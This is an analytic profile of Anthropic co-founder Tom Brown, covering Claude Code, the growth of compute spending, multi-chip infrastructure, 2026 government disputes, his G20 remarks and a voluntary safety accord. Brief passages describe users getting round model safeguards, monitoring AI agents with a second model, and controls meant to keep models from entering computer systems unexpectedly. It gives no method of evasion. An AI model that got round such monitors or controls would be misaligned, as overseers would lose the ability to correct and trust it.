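Claude Code, which lets Claude write, run and change software on a developer's machine, also began inside the company. Boris Cherny, an engineer, hacked it together for himself and his colleagues. Until then Anthropic had bet entirely on its API, expecting thousands of startups to build better products than it could. Brown was surprised when Anthropic's own tool turned out better than the others on the market.

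His explanation, which he offered as "some theory", is that the team treated Claude as a user. At his earlier companies the users had been teachers or single people in New York, and he had asked what they needed. Claude Code has two kinds of user, the developer and the model. A model doing a programmer's job needs tools it can operate and enough context to understand the task. For instance, it can fix a bug much more easily if it can search the files and run the program to see what fails. A host suggested that the same attitude explained the success of MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and Brown agreed.

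He told founders that this was a promising area and that a startup could have built Claude Code too. That may overstate a startup's chances, because Anthropic trains the model and can improve it together with the tool, and it doesn't have to buy Claude at the price it charges everyone else. A host asked what companies such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool built on Claude, should do when their supplier starts competing with them. Brown replied that Anthropic wants to be the best platform for developers and won't be the fastest to find every use. Even if both are true, Anthropic could still compete in whichever use turns out to be the biggest.

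### Spending that triples every year

Brown said humanity was on track for its largest infrastructure buildout ever. Spending on compute for advanced AI was growing about threefold a year, which he called "just bonkers". If that continued, spending would pass that of the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project in 2026. He said the growth was already set for 2026 but a little uncertain for 2027.

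He gave no dollar figures, but we can estimate them. In today's money, the Apollo programme cost a little over $300 billion across 13 years, and the Manhattan Project about $35 billion. For AI spending in 2026 alone to exceed their combined cost, at roughly $360 billion, it had to be about $120 billion in 2025. Tripling each year gives the following path.

| Year | Spending if it triples from $120 billion |
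|---|---|
| 2025 | $120 billion |
| 2026 | $360 billion |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $3.2 trillion |

The last figure is about a tenth of annual US GDP. Tripling can't go on for long, so Brown was sensible to vouch for only one more year of it.

A rough check against capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta easily supports Brown's comparison. The three companies spent about $295 billion in 2025. At the start of 2026 they planned to spend about $505 billion that year, taking the midpoints of the ranges they gave. That planned spending, most of it for AI, was more than Apollo and the Manhattan Project cost combined.

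But those plans are only 1.7 times the previous year's spending. Tripling it would have taken about $885 billion. The totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so spending on AI may have grown faster. But even if the whole $210 billion increase went to AI, AI spending tripled only if it was about $105 billion in 2025, just over a third of that year's total. That seems too low for a year in which all three were building mainly for AI.

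Growth at individual laboratories comes closer to his figure. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, so it roughly tripled each year. Brown buys compute for a similar laboratory, and he may have mistaken its growth for the whole industry's.

Brown expected electricity to be the biggest bottleneck, particularly in the United States, where Anthropic wants to build. Getting the country to permit more data centres was already one of the company's main policy goals, a year before he appeared alongside officials to discuss them. Asked whether the answer was renewables or nuclear power, he said he favoured all of them and wished nuclear plants were easier to build.

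### Three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Brown gave two reasons for using all three. Together the suppliers can offer more chips than any one of them, so Anthropic can use capacity wherever it becomes available. Anthropic can also match the chip to the job, since some are better for training a model and others for inference, which means running it for customers.

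In exchange, he has to split his performance engineers across three platforms, which he called "a ton of extra work". This is an odd choice for someone who had moved GPT-3 from TPUs to GPUs partly to get better software, and Brown acknowledged the tension. He still thinks a reliable software stack matters most, because it lets everyone else experiment quickly, and that more platforms make good software harder to write. He accepts these drawbacks because compute is so scarce.

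Using three kinds of chip soon caused some problems for customers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic explained that three bugs had made Claude's answers worse for some users that August and early September. Two of the bugs involved its TPU servers, and one of those two occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an answer to an English question. Anthropic tries to make Claude behave identically on all three kinds of chip, but each needs its own optimizations and so can have its own bugs.

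The benefits have been large too. In December 2024, at the re:Invent conference keynote where Amazon announced the Rainier cluster, Brown said it would give Anthropic more than five times the computing power of any cluster it had used before. He also presented a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that ran 60% faster on Amazon's newest chips. In October 2025, two months after the interview, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. If Anthropic had written all its software for Nvidia's chips, it would have had to start almost from scratch to use Amazon's or Google's.

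## Speaking beside government officials in 2026

A company that needs this much compute also needs government support, but in 2026 Anthropic had serious disputes with the US government. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" after the two sides failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic sued. In June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the Treasury Secretary that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The department then barred foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company took both models offline for everyone. That weekend Brown spoke several times to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and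 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Talks on 15 June ended without a deal, according to a Wired report cited by Political Wire (2026). The government let some companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and both models were back by 1 July.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about who was to blame. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official says Anthropic knew about the weakness and released the models anyway, while Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable. Cybersecurity experts later told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the weakness alone can't explain why Anthropic faced export controls and other companies didn't, and Axios attributed some of the escalation to personality clashes and poor communication.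 An engineer who could go through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists was clearly useful, but one source denied that Brown ever replaced the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### The G20 conversation

On 2 September Lutnick introduced Brown to ministers at the G20 Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A day earlier a journalist had asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. According to *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026), he replied, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had "done what we asked".

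Brown told the ministers how his friends had first interested him in AI in 2014, and why he came to think it would matter more than the industrial revolution. He said the industrial revolution transformed society but was about our bodies, which are the second most important thing about us, while IANS quotes him as saying "the main thing is our minds."

When engines replaced muscle, people could move to work that needed judgement, because no machine could do it. If machines do the thinking as well, it's much less clear what work people would move to.

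He also described how his timetable had changed. His friends had talked about human-level AI within 50 years. The scaling research of 2019 then provided what he called a recipe for the "exact combinations of compute, data, and model size" that produce a given level of intelligence. He and his colleagues concluded that the breakthrough could come in under 10 years, which would mean before about 2029.

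The recipe was less exact than that, because the scaling laws predict loss. To get a date from them, you also have to guess what loss counts as human-level and how fast labs will raise their spending. In 2020 Brown said he had given the curve only a 60% chance of holding for GPT-3, so he may be remembering more confidence than he had. Still, the forecast has held up well so far. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That falls short of human-level intelligence in every area, but it is far beyond what AI could do in 2019.

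The rest of his message was hopeful. He said advanced models could speed up scientific discovery and help tackle diseases such as cancer, according to the video description in *Tom Brown*. He also urged countries to build more data centres, and said Anthropic aimed to make sure that "things go well for everyone" during a very rapid AI revolution.

### Data centres and the grid

In ABC11's *Policymakers, tech leaders discuss AI growth, workforce needs at G20 event* (2026), Brown called the current construction an industrial build-out without precedent, "even more than the railroads of the 1800s". He is right in dollars, but as a share of the economy, the answer depends on which country's railways you compare it with. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the same event that the industry would invest close to $1 trillion in American infrastructure that year, or about 3% of US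 GDP. British railway investment reached about 7% of national income in 1847.

"I really love Trump's post from earlier this week," he then said, because it pointed out that data centres are "an enormous source of prosperity". He said they bring jobs and taxes, and claimed that they also add power to the grid because of how companies now design them.

The claim about jobs and taxes is partly right. Building a data centre employs a lot of people for a few years, but running one takes far fewer. Many states also waive sales tax on the equipment to attract data centres. Americans are gloomier about AI as a whole. In a May survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 79% expected it to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade and 6% expected it to increase them.

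Brown based his claim about power on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House published in March 2026. AI companies that sign it promise to supply or pay for the new power their data centres need, so that the cost isn't passed on to other customers. Brown said that Anthropic had signed, "as have the other major labs", and that they therefore bring on power "behind the meter" and can give some back to the grid.

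A utility's meter measures the power a customer takes from the public grid. Power behind the meter comes from the customer's side of the meter, for example gas turbines next to the data centre, and goes straight to the computers.

If a data centre needs 1,000 megawatts and its owner builds that much generation on the site, demand on the grid stays roughly the same. If the owner builds 1,200, the spare 200 can go to the grid, provided the site has a connection that can send power out. If the owner builds only 800, the other 200 must come from the grid. Even an owner who normally generates enough may want grid backup in case a turbine breaks down, and the utility then has to keep capacity ready. Power behind the meter therefore mostly keeps a data centre from taking electricity away from others, rather than adding to their supply. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Brown didn't say how much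 power Anthropic's sites would send to the grid.

Evidence from before the pledge suggests the opposite. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that data centres, including ones not yet built, had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for one year. The pledge is meant to address this problem, but most power plants take years to build, so a promise from March 2026 can't have changed much yet.

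Generating power on site can also shift problems onto people who live nearby. In Memphis, residents complained about air pollution from the gas turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI installed to run its data centre. ABC11 found that opponents of new data centres in North Carolina, including around Chapel Hill, were worried about the environment as well as energy use. A pledge about electricity bills doesn't address the environmental worry, and an on-site gas turbine may make it worse.

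### The panel with Huang and Musk

Ten days after the G20 conversation, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should slow the pace of the most advanced AI. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and wrote that slowing down would only help competitors such as China. Huang also opposed a slowdown and advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

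On 29 September Brown appeared on a panel in Washington with Huang and Musk. One of them had supported his chief executive's proposal and the other had opposed it. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, moderated the panel at the launch of America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal services. Descriptions of the video place the launch at the White House, but a Reuters photo caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* places it at the Mellon Auditorium, a few blocks away.

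Brown's contribution is hard to establish. The chapter titles for the first ten minutes name only Huang and Musk. Huang argued that America would win by putting energy first, and Musk said that China has three times America's electricity. That is about right for generating capacity, but China generates closer to two and a half times as much electricity. Another chapter, on "live math", is about five extra gigawatts adding 1% to GDP. That is roughly right if a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, because five would cost $250 billion, or 0.8% of US GDP. But the boost lasts only as long as the building work, and the imported chips don't count towards GDP.

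The descriptions also mention a discussion of monitoring AI agents and a safety pact to "grade each other's homework", but they don't attribute either to a speaker. Without a transcript that identifies the speakers, crediting Brown with either would be a guess, and what he said about safety that day remains unknown.

An AI agent carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser, so its final answer may not reveal everything it did. Monitoring means checking its actions as it works, often with a second model that can raise an alarm or stop it. Grading each other's homework presumably means that companies test their rivals' models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a good reason to look for them, but they may go easy on each other in the hope of getting the same treatment, and they may share blind spots.

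### The accord of 29 September

Later that day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Amodei, not Brown, signed for Anthropic. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

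Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Brown had once made the same comparison about Anthropic's RSP. Courts can't enforce either document. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which could be stricter. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

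The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned that they wouldn't tolerate companies that reported incidents late, but the first meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

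The first firm dates came on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a process for the controls meant to keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review whether they are complying.

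An external auditor is a real improvement on companies checking themselves. But the companies hire the auditors and set their own internal standards. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline has broken its promise but not the law.

### Repairing a relationship or changing the message

The generous reading of Brown's appearances is that safety work now depends partly on officials, who are unlikely to listen to a company they distrust. The best evidence for this is a video meeting in mid-September, when Lutnick and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, discussed AI safety risks with Brown even though Trump had just rejected Amodei's warning. *美상무장관·국방부CTO, 앤트로픽 임원과 AI 안전문제 논의* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, relayed this from Bloomberg. Nobody has made public what they said. But a month later Michael took on building the system through which AI companies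 will report hacks and jailbreaks to the government, so Anthropic has good reason to want someone who can talk to him about safety.

The other reading is that Brown told powerful people what they wanted to hear. Futurism's *Agnus Amodei* quotes a leaked memo from earlier in the year in which Amodei complained that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". In September, Brown, his co-founder, told a room of ministers how much he loved Trump's post. None of Brown's quoted remarks there warned of danger from AI, though a year earlier he had told Y Combinator that models would be scary at some point.

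Liking a post about data centres is much milder than dictator-style praise, and Brown didn't have to change his mind to do it. He had said in August 2025 that getting the country to permit more data centres was one of Anthropic's main policy goals. It was new for him to credit Trump and leave out the risks.

Anthropic also kept giving warnings. Amodei called for a slowdown after the G20 event and repeated the call after Trump objected, so in practice the company's two spokesmen gave different messages. The warnings may also be self-interested. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be using such rhetoric to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

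It's also unclear how much the friendliness achieved. The export controls ended after Anthropic's engineers made fixes that satisfied government testers. Brown's own negotiations with the Pentagon had failed, and the blacklisting ended only when a federal judge struck it down in August. Anthropic is still fighting a second Pentagon designation under a different law. Being on good terms with the White House didn't protect OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model in June at the government's request.

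The generous reading fits the private talks better than the G20 appearance, because the officials in the private talks needed Brown's technical knowledge. At the G20, he spoke mostly about growth, cures and data centres to ministers who will have to decide how their countries regulate AI, although he co-founded a company famous for its warnings about the technology.
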